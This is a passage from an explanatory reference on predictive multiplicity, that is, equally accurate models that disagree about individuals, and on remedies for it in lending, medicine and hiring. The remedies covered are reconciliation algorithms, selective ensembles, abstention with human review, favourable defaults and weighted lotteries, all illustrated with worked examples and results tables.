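Suppose doubling the number of models from 50 to 100 lowers the squared error from 0.150 to 0.149. The expected squared difference between two independent stacks of 50 is then at most 0.004, so their scores will typically differ by about six percentage points or less. The developer can estimate both errors on held-out cases. But the rule measures only agreement. If nearly all the available models are useless, adding more won't change the error, and the two stacks will produce similar but useless scores.

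### What a combined answer hides

Suppose 110 of the lender's 200 models would refuse one applicant and all 200 would refuse another. Under a majority vote, both applicants receive the same refusal, which doesn't show that 90 models would have approved the first. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, describe voting as a compromise that overrides the minority of models although nobody has shown that they were wrong.

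The lender can partly answer this objection by recording how the models split alongside each decision. Combining the models also helps the lender explain a refusal, because the lender can truthfully give reasons averaged over all 200 models.

The rest of the objection is harder to answer. The winner of a 110 to 90 vote depends partly on which models the lender happened to train, and it may not be the answer that past cases support. The lender has evidence from past cases for the 100 disputed applicants above and could use it.

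### Using outcomes to correct a model

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein argue in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) that conflicting risk scores can usually be reconciled, contrary to what Marx and colleagues assumed. If two models give the same large group very different average risks, the observed rate can't be close to both averages. At least one model is therefore wrong about the group, and comparing its average with the observed rate gives the size of the error.

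Their method, Reconcile, needs two settings. One is the gap in scores that counts as a disagreement, which they call ε (unrelated to the tolerance for competing models). The other, α, is the share of people on whom the models may still disagree at the end. The method works as follows:

1. Find everyone whose two scores differ by more than ε. If they make up less than α of all people, stop.
2. Separate the people to whom A gives the higher score from those to whom B does.
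3. In each group, compare each model's average score with the observed rate.
4. Pick the group and the model for which (share of people) × (error in the average)² is largest. Shift that model's score for everyone in the group by the size of the error.
5. Start again with the corrected model.

In the example, the disputed group contains 10% of people, A's average score is 0.70, B's is 0.40, and the observed rate is 0.45. A is 0.25 too high and B is 0.05 too low, so Reconcile lowers A's score for all 100 people to 0.45.

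This correction must reduce A's squared error. Before it, the 45 people who defaulted each contribute (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09, and the 55 who repaid each contribute 0.70² = 0.49, for a total of 31.0. Afterwards the contributions are 0.3025 and 0.2025, for a total of 24.75. The total has fallen by 6.25, or 0.00625 per person across all 1,000. Roth and colleagues prove the general rule:

fall in squared error = (share of people in the group) × (size of the correction)².

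Here it gives 0.1 × 0.25² = 0.00625.

The models now differ by 0.05 on this group. If ε is 0.10, Reconcile stops, although B's average is still 0.05 too low. Outcomes vary by chance, but a group of 100 is large enough to justify correcting A. With 45 defaults among 100 people, a 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 35% to 55%, which excludes A's original 0.70 but not B's 0.40.

Roth and colleagues conclude that predictive multiplicity comes from restricting developers to a fixed class of models, such as linear classifiers. The correction is possible because the corrected model can fall outside its original class, but this is a drawback if the developer chose a simple model so that people could read it. For example, a scoring system that staff add up by hand becomes harder to follow once its result also depends on whether a second model gave a lower score.

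### Why the corrections stop and how much data they need

As long as the models disagree about at least a share α of people, one of the two groups in step 2 holds at least α/2. In that group the two averages differ by more than ε, so at least one of them is off by ε/2 or more. Correcting it reduces the squared error by at least

(α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8.

Reconcile rounds its corrections slightly, which still leaves a reduction of at least αε²/16. Squared error can't fall below zero, so the corrections must end after at most

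(error of A + error of B) × 16/(αε²)

rounds. With α = 0.05, ε = 0.2 and a starting error of 0.18 for each model, the limit is 2,880 rounds.

In practice, the method stops much sooner. Behzad and colleagues ran it 4,517 times with these two settings, on pairs of models from five datasets, including COMPAS and Adult. It took between one and seven rounds, and disagreement on test cases fell to zero in nearly every run.

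The outcomes have to come from cases that the developer didn't use to train either model. A model often fits its own training cases too closely, so on those cases it may show no error to correct. Roth and colleagues prove that a number of fresh cases on the order of

1/(α³ε²)

is enough, leaving aside logarithmic terms. At α = 0.05 and ε = 0.2, this is 200,000 cases. Halving ε multiplies the number by four, and halving α multiplies it by eight. It doesn't depend on how complicated the models are or how many facts they use.

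A lender with 10,000 spare cases is far short of that number. But the formula covers the worst case, and Behzad and colleagues got their results by correcting the models on only a fifth of each dataset and testing them on another fifth. The lender can try the method, but it has to check the outcome on a further set of cases because the guarantee doesn't apply to so few.

### Three methods for a whole set of models

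Reconcile takes two models at a time, and a lender with 200 models has 19,900 pairs. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) propose three methods for a whole set of models. A developer can use the methods separately or together.

Outlier correction changes the recorded outcomes. An outlier is a person whose outcome differs widely from the models' average prediction, such as a borrower who defaulted although the models predicted a very low risk. In the training data, the developer flips each outlier's outcome and retrains the models. In the validation data, which the other two methods use to find errors, the developer replaces the outcome with the models' average prediction.

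Local patching corrects one model's score for one new person. It finds the most similar people in the validation data and checks whether the model's scores for them were mostly too low or too high. If they were mostly too low, it raises the new person's score by the average shortfall among the people the model scored too low. It drops the correction if the correction would increase the squared error among these similar people.

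That rule can overshoot. Suppose four of an applicant's five nearest neighbours defaulted, and the model gave the applicant and all five neighbours a risk of 0.50. The average shortfall among the four is 0.50, so the applicant's score rises to 1.00, although one neighbour repaid. The check on squared error doesn't prevent this, because the error among the neighbours falls from 0.25 to 0.20. A correction based on the average of all five would have raised the score only to 0.80.

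Pairwise reconciliation adapts Reconcile in four ways:

- It starts with the pairs of models that disagree most.
- Within the disputed group, it corrects the model with the larger squared error.
- It moves that model partly towards the observed rate and partly towards the original average of all the models.
- It keeps a correction only if the model's squared error on the group falls by a minimum amount. It then applies the same shift to new people over whom the same two models disagree in the same direction.

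In the experiments, the observed rate and the original average had equal weight. If the average score of all the models for the 100 disputed applicants were 0.55, A would move by half of −0.25 plus half of −0.15, which is −0.20. It would end at 0.50 rather than 0.45, and its squared error over all 1,000 people would fall by 0.006 rather than 0.00625. The lender would give up a little accuracy to bring the models closer together.

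### Results on four datasets

Haghighat and colleagues tested the methods on Adult, COMPAS and two sets of census data, with 6,172 to 88,071 people in each. They used 60% of each dataset for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. From a pool of models of several types, they kept the 25 with the lowest validation error, and they repeated everything with ten random seeds. The disagreement rate is the share of people whose scores from two models differ by more than 0.05, averaged over all pairs of models. The table gives each change as a percentage of the result from simple averaging, so an accuracy change of +0.28% would raise 85% to about 85.2%.

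| Dataset and prediction | Pairwise reconciliation: disagreement rate | Pairwise reconciliation: accuracy | Local patching: disagreement rate | Local patching: accuracy | Best single model: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | −99.67% | +0.28% | −39.95% | −0.49% | +0.37% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | −99.77% | −0.73% | −18.93% | −1.82% | +0.43% |
| Folk Mobility (recent move) | −90.53% | +0.99% | −20.82% | −0.80% | −0.06% |
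| Folk Travel (long commute) | −96.06% | +2.58% | −21.86% | −4.19% | +2.61% |

Pairwise reconciliation removed nearly all gaps larger than 0.05 with little effect on accuracy, but smaller gaps remained. The average distance between a person's lowest and highest scores fell by 85% on Adult and 70% on Folk Mobility, which would shrink a range of 20 points to about 3 and 6 points, respectively.

Reconciliation improved accuracy over averaging, but the best single model (last column) was slightly more accurate than the reconciled set on three of the four datasets. Reconciliation did clearly better than both alternatives only on Folk Mobility.

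Local patching reduced disagreement less and lowered accuracy everywhere. Haghighat and colleagues suspect that five neighbours were too few. They value the method because it brought predictions closer, by average absolute difference, to the outcomes of 30 similar people. However, that measure rewards overconfidence. If 24 of the 30 had the outcome, a score of 0.80 is off by 0.32 on average, while a score of 1.00 is off by 0.20. On all four datasets, majority voting improved this measure more than any method involving patching, even though voting corrects no errors. The improvement from patching is therefore weak evidence that it removes bias.

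Outlier correction alone did not consistently reduce disagreement. Using it with pairwise reconciliation reduced disagreement by 57% to 67%, less than reconciliation alone did. It improved accuracy by about one percent on COMPAS and made little difference elsewhere.

The 25 models did not have to perform within a fixed tolerance of the best one, so some may not count as competing models. The validation cases were also used to select the models, tune the settings and calculate the corrections, whereas Roth and colleagues require cases that had no part in building the models. A group as small as 15 people could trigger a correction. If the observed rate in a group of that size is 45%, the 95% interval extends about 25 percentage points on either side, as much as the whole correction to model A. The test cases were separate, though, so the measured results don't depend on the guarantee.

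### What agreement proves

If a developer replaced every model with the average of the original 25, the disagreement rate would fall to zero, but the predictions would be exactly as accurate as averaging. A low disagreement rate is therefore not evidence that the predictions improved. Improvement has to be measured against outcomes on new cases, and measured this way, the improvements in the table range from −0.73% to +2.58%.

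Corrected models can also share a bias. Behzad and colleagues point out that Reconcile changes scores only where the two models disagreed at the start, so it never corrects an error that both make. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, neural networks that read chest X-rays consistently misclassified some images. Combining the networks made their predictions more stable, but they still misclassified these images. If a lender's models all overestimate the risk of self-employed applicants, reconciling them will leave that overestimate in place.

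Relabelling outliers raises a more basic objection, because it changes the evidence to suit the models. Suppose 1,000 applicants each have a 5% risk of default, and 50 of them default. Those 50 look like outliers, but 50 defaults is the number to expect from a 5% risk. If the developer flips all their outcomes, the retrained models will learn that such people never default. Haghighat and colleagues flipped 2% of the training outcomes, about 390 people in the Adult dataset. They tested accuracy against the original outcomes, so their reported results are sound. But replacing validation outcomes with the models' own average removes some of the evidence that could have shown the models to be wrong. A developer who has reason to think an outcome was recorded incorrectly should check the record, because disagreement with the models is not enough to establish an error.

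A group's average doesn't show any one person's risk either. Of the 100 disputed applicants, 50 might have had a 90% risk of default and 50 no risk. The observed rate would still be 45%, and Reconcile would still give everyone about that score. Roth and colleagues give a similar example of a forecaster who sees rain on half of all days, in no detectable pattern, and can't tell whether each day had a 50% chance of rain or whether the wet days were certain from the start. They say explicitly that their method guarantees that the models will agree, but not that the scores they agree on will be true.

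Every applicant belongs to many groups with different default rates, such as people over 50, people with two credit cards and people who rent. Philosophers call the problem of choosing among them the reference class problem. Reconcile selects the group for which the two models disagree in the same direction. This is hard to explain to an applicant, since "We raised your risk estimate because one model had given you a lower score than another" doesn't mention anything the applicant did.

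Roth and colleagues consider an objection from someone they call Kasey, who belongs to the 1% of people on whom the corrected models still disagree. Kasey objects that the models' agreement on the other 99% is no help to someone in that 1%. They reply that so few people are in this position that the organisation can put extra effort into each case, such as by consulting a panel of experts. This is reasonable for those people, but it doesn't help anyone about whom the models now agree and are wrong.

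### Different starting models, different agreements

The four classifiers in the first table of this reference show how much the result depends on the starting pair. A positive prediction counts as a score of 1 and a negative one as 0.

Classifiers A and B disagree about the 50 people with x₁ = 1. A predicts 1 for all of them and B predicts 0, while half of them have a positive outcome. Reconcile corrects both models' predictions for this group to 0.5. The models now agree about everyone and their squared error has halved, but they still can't distinguish the people in this group with positive outcomes from those with negative ones.

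Classifiers A and D also disagree about 50 people, but A gives the higher score to 25 of them and D gives the higher score to the other 25. All 50 have negative outcomes. Reconcile processes each group separately, lowers the wrong score to 0 in both, and produces two models that predict all 100 people correctly.

Two of the six possible pairs lead to perfect predictions, and the other four leave 50 people with a score of 0.5. Bringing in D after reconciling A with B helps, but 25 people still have a score of 0.5. A developer who began with A and D would have predicted the outcomes of those 25 people correctly.

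The effect also appears in real data. Behzad and colleagues applied Reconcile to a set of models by correcting two, keeping one of them, correcting it together with the next, and so on. On Adult, one order ended with a squared error of 0.155 and another with 0.146. On COMPAS, changing the order changed the remaining ambiguity and discrepancy, measured as differences in scores, by more than 0.1. Haghighat and colleagues always begin with the pairs that disagree most, which removes the arbitrary order. The result still depends on which 25 models they start with, and their disagreement rate only compares models within one run, so it doesn't measure how much the final scores vary between runs.

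Two lenders could therefore each get their own models to agree fully and still give the same applicant different answers. Roth and colleagues would reply that the lenders can reconcile their final models too, provided they share a set of outcomes. They also propose contestable models, which anyone can challenge by naming a large group for which the average prediction is wrong. If the data confirm the error, the model is changed. The number of challenges that can be checked against one stored set of cases grows exponentially with the size of the set. An advocacy group could use this scheme to report an error shared by all of a lender's models, which comparing the models would never reveal.

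A good starting model can compensate for a bad one. When Behzad and colleagues replaced some models in a set with random guesses, two or three replacements spoiled a majority vote, but the Reconcile sequence stayed accurate as long as one good model remained. When they gave one model random predictions for a racial minority, correcting it against a better model restored most of its accuracy for that group. They also prove limits on how far the corrected models' errors can differ, but these are too loose to be informative at the settings they used. The limit on squared error is 4 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the limit for a minority applies only if the group contains at least 97% of people, so the measured improvements are better evidence than the proofs. Protection against random guessing also matters little for competing models, because the tolerance would already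 have excluded a model that guesses randomly.

The Reconcile sequence had a squared error 0.032 lower than majority voting but 0.130 higher than averaging, both of which are simpler ways to combine a set of models. The comparison with voting may be somewhat unfair, because squared error heavily penalizes a wrong yes-or-no vote. Behzad and colleagues suggest that a correction can overshoot for some people, since it shifts the predictions for a whole group by the same amount.

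### Close scores and opposite decisions

Reconcile ignores the cut-off. With ε = 0.05, it counts scores of 19% and 22% as agreeing, even if the lender refuses anyone above 20%.

*Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (Du, Ngo and Wu, 2024) shows that reconciling models can make decisions worse. The proof holds for a range of values, and the table uses one of them. In that example, half the patients are healthy and half are ill, and a hospital treats anyone with a score above 0.50.

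| | Score for healthy patients | Score for ill patients | Squared error | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 0.40 (no treatment) | 0.20 (no treatment) | 0.40 | 50% |
| Model F | 0.60 (treatment) | 0.40 (no treatment) | 0.36 | 100% |
| Model E after correction | 0.60 (treatment) | 0.40 (no treatment) | 0.36 | 100% |

F gives every patient a score 0.20 higher than E does. The observed rate of illness is 50%, which matches F's average score of 0.50 but not E's of 0.30, so Reconcile raises all of E's scores by 0.20. The two models then agree completely and E's squared error is lower, but the hospital now treats all the healthy patients and none of the ill ones.

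The example is extreme because F was wrong about every patient from the start, and a hospital that compared error rates would never have counted E and F as equally accurate. But the example still shows that a lower squared error doesn't guarantee better decisions, and that the measure used to define competing models should suit the decision.

Du and colleagues propose ReDCal, a method that finds groups in which the two models recommend different actions. It corrects whichever model misjudges the consequences of those actions more, then adjusts that model's scores until they match outcomes on average among the people who would receive each action. They prove that the final models recommend the same action for nearly everyone, except where both models predict little difference between the options. They also prove that the loss from wrong decisions rises by at most a small amount that the developer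 can set.

ReDCal was tested on photographs of skin lesions, with two neural networks that were each about 88% accurate and a choice between treating and not treating. On new cases, it reduced the loss from wrong decisions more than Reconcile did, but reduced the squared error less. Its main requirement is that the developer know in advance the loss from each kind of mistake, or at least have a list of possible losses. A hospital may be able to provide this. A company that sells one model to many deployers would have to ask each of them, and a deployer that later changed its cut-off would need a new correction.

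### What to report once the models agree

After reconciliation, a provider could truthfully state that its models agree on 99% of applicants. A deployer might take this to mean that the data determine 99% of decisions, when the developer produced much of the agreement by changing the models. The provider of the imaginary credit model described earlier could prevent this misunderstanding by adding these entries to its report:

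| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Disagreement before correction | Ambiguity at least 14%; an estimated 3% of applicants with a conflict ratio above 0.4 |
| Disagreement after correction | Ambiguity at least 1%, at the cut-off in use |
| Cases used for corrections | 8,000 past applicants who had no part in training or selecting the models |
| Corrections made | 12 groups of 150 to 900 people; largest change in score 0.11 |
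| Recorded outcomes changed | None |
| Test error | 18.0% before, 17.8% after; under 25: 21.5% before, 21.9% after |
| Repeat with 200 newly trained models | 4% of applicants would receive a different decision |
| On request | Original models, corrected models and the list of corrections (auditors); both conflict ratios for any applicant (deployers) |

The repeat run is the most informative of the new entries. It shows that 4% of applicants would receive a different decision if the provider had started with other models, although only 1% receive conflicting predictions within the corrected set. The 4% figure better reflects how arbitrary the final decisions still are. The repeat run roughly doubles the computation required.

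The entry on error shows that the corrections helped applicants as a whole but slightly increased the error for those under 25, so an overall improvement isn't enough. The increase of 0.4 percentage points amounts to four of the 1,000 young people in the test data and may be due to chance. The provider should check it on more cases before dismissing it or reversing the corrections.

Staff need the original conflict ratio as well. If the loan officer's screen shows only the corrected models' results, the officer will see unanimous agreement on an applicant over whom the original models split 110 to 90. The screen should show both ratios and the number of past cases behind any correction that applied to the applicant. The officer has some reason to rely on the new agreement if the correction is based on 900 cases, but very little if it is based on 15.

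## Human review, favourable defaults and lotteries for disputed cases

Combining or correcting the models still gives every applicant an automatic decision, even an applicant on whom the original models split 110 to 90. A lender can instead withhold the automatic decision in such cases, which researchers call abstention. Staff can then review the applications, or the lender can approve them all, or draw lots if there are too few loans for everyone.

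The simplest rule is a conflict threshold. Suppose a lender with 200 models sets the threshold at 0.4. All 200 models assess each application, and the system decides automatically if no more than 80 of them are in the minority. Otherwise, the application goes to a human reviewer. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend using conflict between models to identify cases that need human oversight. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, because an applicant with 80 dissenting models hardly differs from one with 81, but crossing it changes only who decides the case, and the result may stay the same.

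### Answering only when the vote is clear

*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* replaces the fixed threshold with a statistical test. A lender's models are only a sample of those its training procedure could produce, so the majority among them may not be the majority among all possible models. The method has four steps:

1. Train n models, each with fresh random choices, such as a new seed.
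2. Count the votes for the two most common predictions about a person.
3. Calculate how often a vote at least this lopsided would occur if both predictions were equally common among all possible models.
4. If that probability is no more than a chosen limit α, such as 5%, give the majority's prediction. Otherwise, withhold it.

The paper proves that the chance of giving a prediction other than the most common one among all possible models is at most α. How large a majority this takes depends on the number of models. At α = 5%, the test works out as follows:

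| Number of models | Smallest majority that produces an answer | Conflict ratio at that vote |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | None (5 to 0 is not enough) | – |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 115 to 85 | 0.425 |
| 10,000 | 5,099 to 4,901 | 0.49 |

With enough models, even a nearly even split passes, because the test establishes only which side has the majority, not how large it is. This suits a lender that wants the same answer each time it retrains, but it does little to protect an applicant whom 4,901 of 10,000 equally accurate models would have accepted. To protect that applicant, a lender needs a conflict threshold that stays fixed however many models it uses.

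The experiments used neural networks that differed only in their random seed. The error rates below are calculated from the paper's results, which count a withheld prediction as an error.

| Dataset | Withheld with 10 models | Error on the rest | Error if all 10 models simply vote on everyone | Withheld with 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 4.3% | 14.3% | 15.7% | 2.4% |
| Taiwanese credit | 3.9% | 16.8% | 17.8% | 2.3% |
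| Warfarin dosing | 5.0% | 30.5% | 31.2% | 3.1% |
| German credit | 29.1% | 18.8% | 25.4% | 16.5% |

The German credit dataset is the outlier because it has only 800 cases. Single models conflicted over 57% of its test cases, compared with 4% to 10% in the other datasets. Selective ensembles of ten or more models never gave opposite answers to the same test case. However, this count excludes cases where one ensemble answers and another abstains, so the lender's choice of models can still determine whether an applicant gets an instant decision or has to wait.

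A real lender would probably have to withhold more, because its models would also differ in their training data. When the paper varied the data, it left out only one training case at a time.

### Abstaining when self-consistency is low

Cooper and colleagues withhold a prediction when the self-consistency of the models' predictions for that person is below a minimum, which they set at 0.75 in their experiments. With 101 models, this allows no more than 14 to disagree with the majority. The rule is much stricter than the vote test at α = 5%, which would accept 40 disagreeing models. Their models also differ in training data as well as seed.

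| Data and model type | Groups | Withheld | Average error of a single model | Error on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | Non-white / white | 23.2% / 22.1% | 33.0% / 33.2% | 27.9% / 29.0% |
| COMPAS, random forests | Non-white / white | 53.9% / 53.6% | 36.9% / 35.9% | 23.3% / 23.9% |
| Adult, random forests | Women / men | 11.2% / 28.4% | 9.0% / 21.2% | 4.2% / 10.7% |
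| Taiwanese credit, logistic regression | Women / men | 2.1% / 2.5% | 17.8% / 20.9% | 17.0% / 20.1% |
| Taiwanese credit, random forests | Women / men | 24.0% / 28.1% | 20.5% / 23.3% | 12.0% / 13.9% |

Withholding disputed cases lowers the error rate on the rest because the models do badly on the cases withheld. Among the withheld Adult cases, the error rate was close to 40%, compared with about 8% for the rest. A provider that advertised only the 8% would be leaving out the cases it had passed to someone else. It should also report the share of cases withheld and the error rate of the whole process after reviewers have decided the withheld cases.

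Cooper and colleagues withhold fewer cases by combining the models into groups and checking whether the groups agree. On COMPAS, with 101 groups of 51 random forests each, the share withheld dropped from about 54% to 11%, but the error on the remaining cases rose to between 30% and 32%. Voting within each group hid much of the disagreement between single models before it was measured. The lender therefore has to decide whether to treat a case as disputed when single models disagree or only when groups do.

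Abstention can also change which decisions remain automatic. In the Taiwanese credit data, single random forests predicted default for about 15% of women and 17% of men. With abstention, the system predicted default for 4% of the women and 5% of the men whose cases it still decided. As a share of everyone in the data, automatic predictions of default fell by about four fifths. For a lender with similar data, most applications that would have been refused automatically would go to human review instead.

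On COMPAS, the gap between groups in the automatic decisions widened after abstention. Single random forests predicted reoffending for 48% of non-white and 35% of white defendants. After abstention, the shares were 46% and 21%. An audit of the automatic half alone would therefore find a gap almost twice as large. This doesn't make the whole process less fair, because the withheld half still awaits decisions, so auditors should examine both halves together.

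### The workload and the wait

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan, the models' conflict ratio is above the threshold for 8% of them, and each review takes 20 minutes. Reviewing those 800 cases would take about 267 hours, or between seven and eight weeks for one person working 35 hours a week. At the 3% in the sample report, it would take 100 hours. If the lender had to withhold 54%, as with random forests on COMPAS, it would take 1,800 hours.

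Whether this is worth paying for depends on how often the reviewers are right. If the automatic decision is wrong for 40% of the 800 applicants, it makes 320 errors. Reviewers who are wrong 30% of the time would make 240, so the lender would spend about three hours and 20 minutes of staff time for each error avoided. Reviewers who are also wrong 40% of the time would give the applicants a hearing without reducing the number of errors.

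The applicants bear the delay. If 800 cases arrive each month and staff can review only 700, the queue grows by 100 cases a month, and after six months a new applicant waits almost a month. Someone who needs a car repaired to get to work may by then have taken a more expensive loan elsewhere. The delay may also affect some groups more than others. In the Adult data, the share of withheld cases was two and a half times as high for men as for women. Cooper and colleagues argue that withholding more of one group's cases can still be better than deciding them more arbitrarily and less accurately, and they found such large differences uncommon. Their argument depends on withheld cases going to a process that works and is reasonably quick. A lender could publish a deadline for reviews, report waiting times by group, and hire more staff or change the threshold if it misses the deadline.

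### Whether reviewers are more consistent than the models

Passing a case to a person may replace one arbitrary decision with another. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) point out in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that judges often disagree with each other about the same case, and also disagree with their own earlier decisions in similar cases. *(De)Noise* (2024) describes three proposals for making human decisions more consistent: replacing people with algorithms, giving them algorithmic advice, and having them follow a common procedure for gathering and weighing information. The common procedure is the most useful of the three for disputed cases, because the other two work by predicting the correct decision, which the models have failed to do reliably in those cases.

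The best evidence on how professionals treat disputed scores comes from university admissions. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two models for a selective American university, one trained on a single year of past applications and the other on two. Each model scored applicants' chance of admission from 1 to 10. The models performed similarly but gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants. For each application, admissions officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random.

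Among applicants with two different scores, showing officers the higher one raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.21). Larger gaps between the scores had no consistent effect, though the groups with these gaps were small. When the first model's score was three points higher, the university admitted 5.3% of applicants whose officers saw the higher score and 1.6% of those whose officers saw the lower one. When the second model's score was five points higher, it admitted none of the applicants whose officers saw the higher score and 4.7% of those whose officers saw the lower one.

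Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of model had little effect on the officers' decisions. The average result is less conclusive than it looks. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, and the university admitted only about 4% of these applicants, so the higher score might still have improved an applicant's chances by a quarter.

The officers also had much more information than the models, including recommendation letters, and they used the score mainly to decide which files needed early attention. A loan officer who sees only the form that the models have already processed doesn't have this advantage. The experiment also didn't compare two officers' decisions on the same application, so it doesn't show whether a different officer would have admitted the same people.

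Other studies that Lee and colleagues cite show that human discretion can reduce or increase unfairness. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screened calls about child welfare narrowed the gap between Black and white children's rates of referral for investigation from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%. In Kentucky, judges replaced recommended bail conditions with harsher ones more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. Sele and Chugunova found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

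A lender can measure its own reviewers' consistency by giving 100 of the 800 disputed applications to two reviewers who work separately, which takes about 33 additional hours. Suppose the models split 120 to 80 on each of these applications, so two randomly chosen models disagree about 48% of the time. If the two reviewers disagree on 25 of the 100, they are more consistent than the models. They may still share a prejudice, so the lender should also compare their decisions with later repayments and look for differences between groups.

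### Giving disputed applicants the favourable outcome

The lender can avoid both the review and the wait by accepting everyone on whom the models disagree too much. In the survey by Meyer and colleagues, this option was more popular than keeping the original decision but less popular than human review. It works best when a mistaken acceptance costs little and the organisation can afford to accept everyone who qualifies. For example, a clinic that reminds patients who are likely to miss an appointment can also remind every patient on whom the models disagree, for almost nothing.

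For loans, the cost depends on the kind of error as well as the number of errors. Suppose the lender's model would accept half of the 800 disputed applicants and refuse the other half:

| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Model accepts | 340 | 60 |
| Model refuses | 260 | 140 |

The model makes 320 errors by accepting 60 people who would default and refusing 260 who would repay. If the lender accepts all 800, it makes 200 errors, all of them defaults. Suppose it earns $500 on each repaid loan and loses $2,000 on each default. The 400 additional loans bring in $130,000 and lose $280,000, so the rule costs the lender $150,000 even though it reduces the number of errors by more than a third. The rule would make money only if a default cost less than about 1.9 times what the lender earns on a repaid loan.

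Under this rule, a lender could also become more or less generous by changing the tolerance, a technical setting that few people look at, because a wider tolerance usually makes more applicants count as disputed. The lender should fix the tolerance and the conflict threshold before it knows whom they will benefit.

Sometimes it isn't clear which outcome is favourable. If the models disagree about whether a patient's tumour is malignant, the patient may be harmed by unnecessary surgery or by missing surgery they need. In bail decisions, release is favourable to the defendant, but other people bear part of the risk. In these cases, a standing rule in the person's favour can't replace a judgement about the individual.

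The rule fails when the number of places is fixed. Suppose an employer has 100 interview slots, and its models agree on accepting 80 applicants but disagree on another 60. Only 20 slots remain, so the employer cannot accept all 60, and any further ranking brings back the problem of which model to trust.

### The same rule at every door

An arbitrary refusal does less harm if the applicant can try elsewhere. Creel and Hellman therefore object less to arbitrariness itself than to a single arbitrary rule that excludes the same people across a whole sector. Suppose three employers each interview 25 of the same 100 equally qualified applicants, for a total of 75 interviews. If all three use the same rule, 75 people get no interview. If each employer draws lots independently, about 42 people get none (0.75³ ≈ 0.42).

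The difference would be smaller for jobs, because a person can attend three interviews but usually takes only one job. When the most popular applicants decline their other offers, those employers hire someone further down their lists.

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls it a systemic failure when someone gets a bad outcome from every decision-maker, and gives the first mathematical definition of such homogeneous outcomes. It adds that some universal rejections are justified, such as when would-be lawyers haven't passed the bar exam. The objection to universal rejection therefore applies to people whom a reasonable rule could have accepted.

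Hiring data show that shared models cause some of this exclusion. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) studied employers that screen applicants with models from the company pymetrics. Some of these models serve several employers, so when one rejects an applicant for one employer, it automatically rejects them for the others that use it. An applicant would need to submit 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the employers decided independently. By contrast, an earlier study of 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms found that applicants were rejected everywhere at almost exactly the rate that independent decisions would produce.

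Using different algorithms can also help the employers. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that when several decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can become worse overall, even if that algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives for each of them separately.

Not everyone accepts the case against a shared algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) warns against relying on a quick analogy with agriculture, where planting a single crop exposes the whole harvest to one disease. It also examines the objection that a shared algorithm gives people too little scope to improve their prospects honestly and makes the system too easy to game. The two parts of this objection are in tension, because applicants who know how a single rule works can prepare for it, and some of that preparation will be worthwhile.

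A bank should treat two applicants with identical files alike, but it doesn't have to reach the same decision as another bank. Reconciling final models across lenders would remove contradictory answers, but it would also remove an applicant's chance of a different answer elsewhere, which is a reason to hesitate before asking lenders to do it. Ganesh and colleagues advise developers who have no deliberate reason for a choice to make it arbitrarily where they can, instead of following the conventions that other firms share. The resulting variety doesn't help someone who faces a single tax authority or whose town has only one lender.

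### Lotteries for scarce places

Jain and colleagues argue that organisations that rely on machine learning to allocate scarce goods should often use a lottery. They start from the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness, in which a person has a claim to a good when fairness requires that they receive it, for example because of need or merit. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and the first has a 51% chance of surviving the transplant while the second has a 49% chance. Always choosing the first patient gives the second no chance of receiving the kidney, although their claims are almost equal. A lottery weighted by the strength of their claims gives both patients a chance, with a slightly better one for the patient whose claim is stronger.

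They also argue that the organisation doesn't know exactly how strong each claim is. A model's score is an estimate, and if the organisation always follows it, the same people bear the effects of any mistake. Those effects build up if several organisations do this, or if one refusal weakens a person's next application.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a lottery can be very unfair when claims differ greatly. If one patient has a 99% chance of survival and the other 1%, few people would want even a weighted draw. Jain and colleagues accept this and propose a partial lottery, which gives some places to the people with the strongest claims and allocates the rest by lot among those near the cut-off.

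They also propose a version that uses disagreement between models. Applicants receive a place if every model ranks them high enough for one. If only some models do, they enter the draw with a weight equal to the share of models that do. Suppose one place is left and three applicants enter the draw, supported by nine, six and three of 11 models. These numbers add up to 18, so the applicants' chances are 9/18, 6/18 and 3/18, or 50%, 33% and 17%.

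Jain and colleagues tested this method on Swiss unemployment records, using 11 models trained on resampled data. The aim was to help the quarter of people most at risk of remaining unemployed for at least a year. The table shows how many of every 1,000 places went to people who did remain unemployed that long.

| Model type | Share of places in the lottery | No lottery | Lottery weighted by the models | Same amount of lottery, near the cut-off |
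|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14.0% | 631 | 629 | 628 |
| Random forests | 32.2% | 643 | 641 | 637 |
| Decision trees | 73.7% | 629 | 615 | 589 |

Drawing lots for almost a third of the places misdirected two more places in every 1,000 with random forests and 14 more with decision trees. The increase was small with random forests because their predictions for the people in the lottery were so uncertain that the ranking carried little information. In simulations where three or more decision-makers each chose a quarter of the applicants, a partial lottery that reduced the expected benefit by 2% cut the share of people rejected by every decision-maker by more than 20%. That result depends on how claims are distributed and on how closely the decision-makers' rankings agreed before the lottery.

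### Merit, accountability and public dislike

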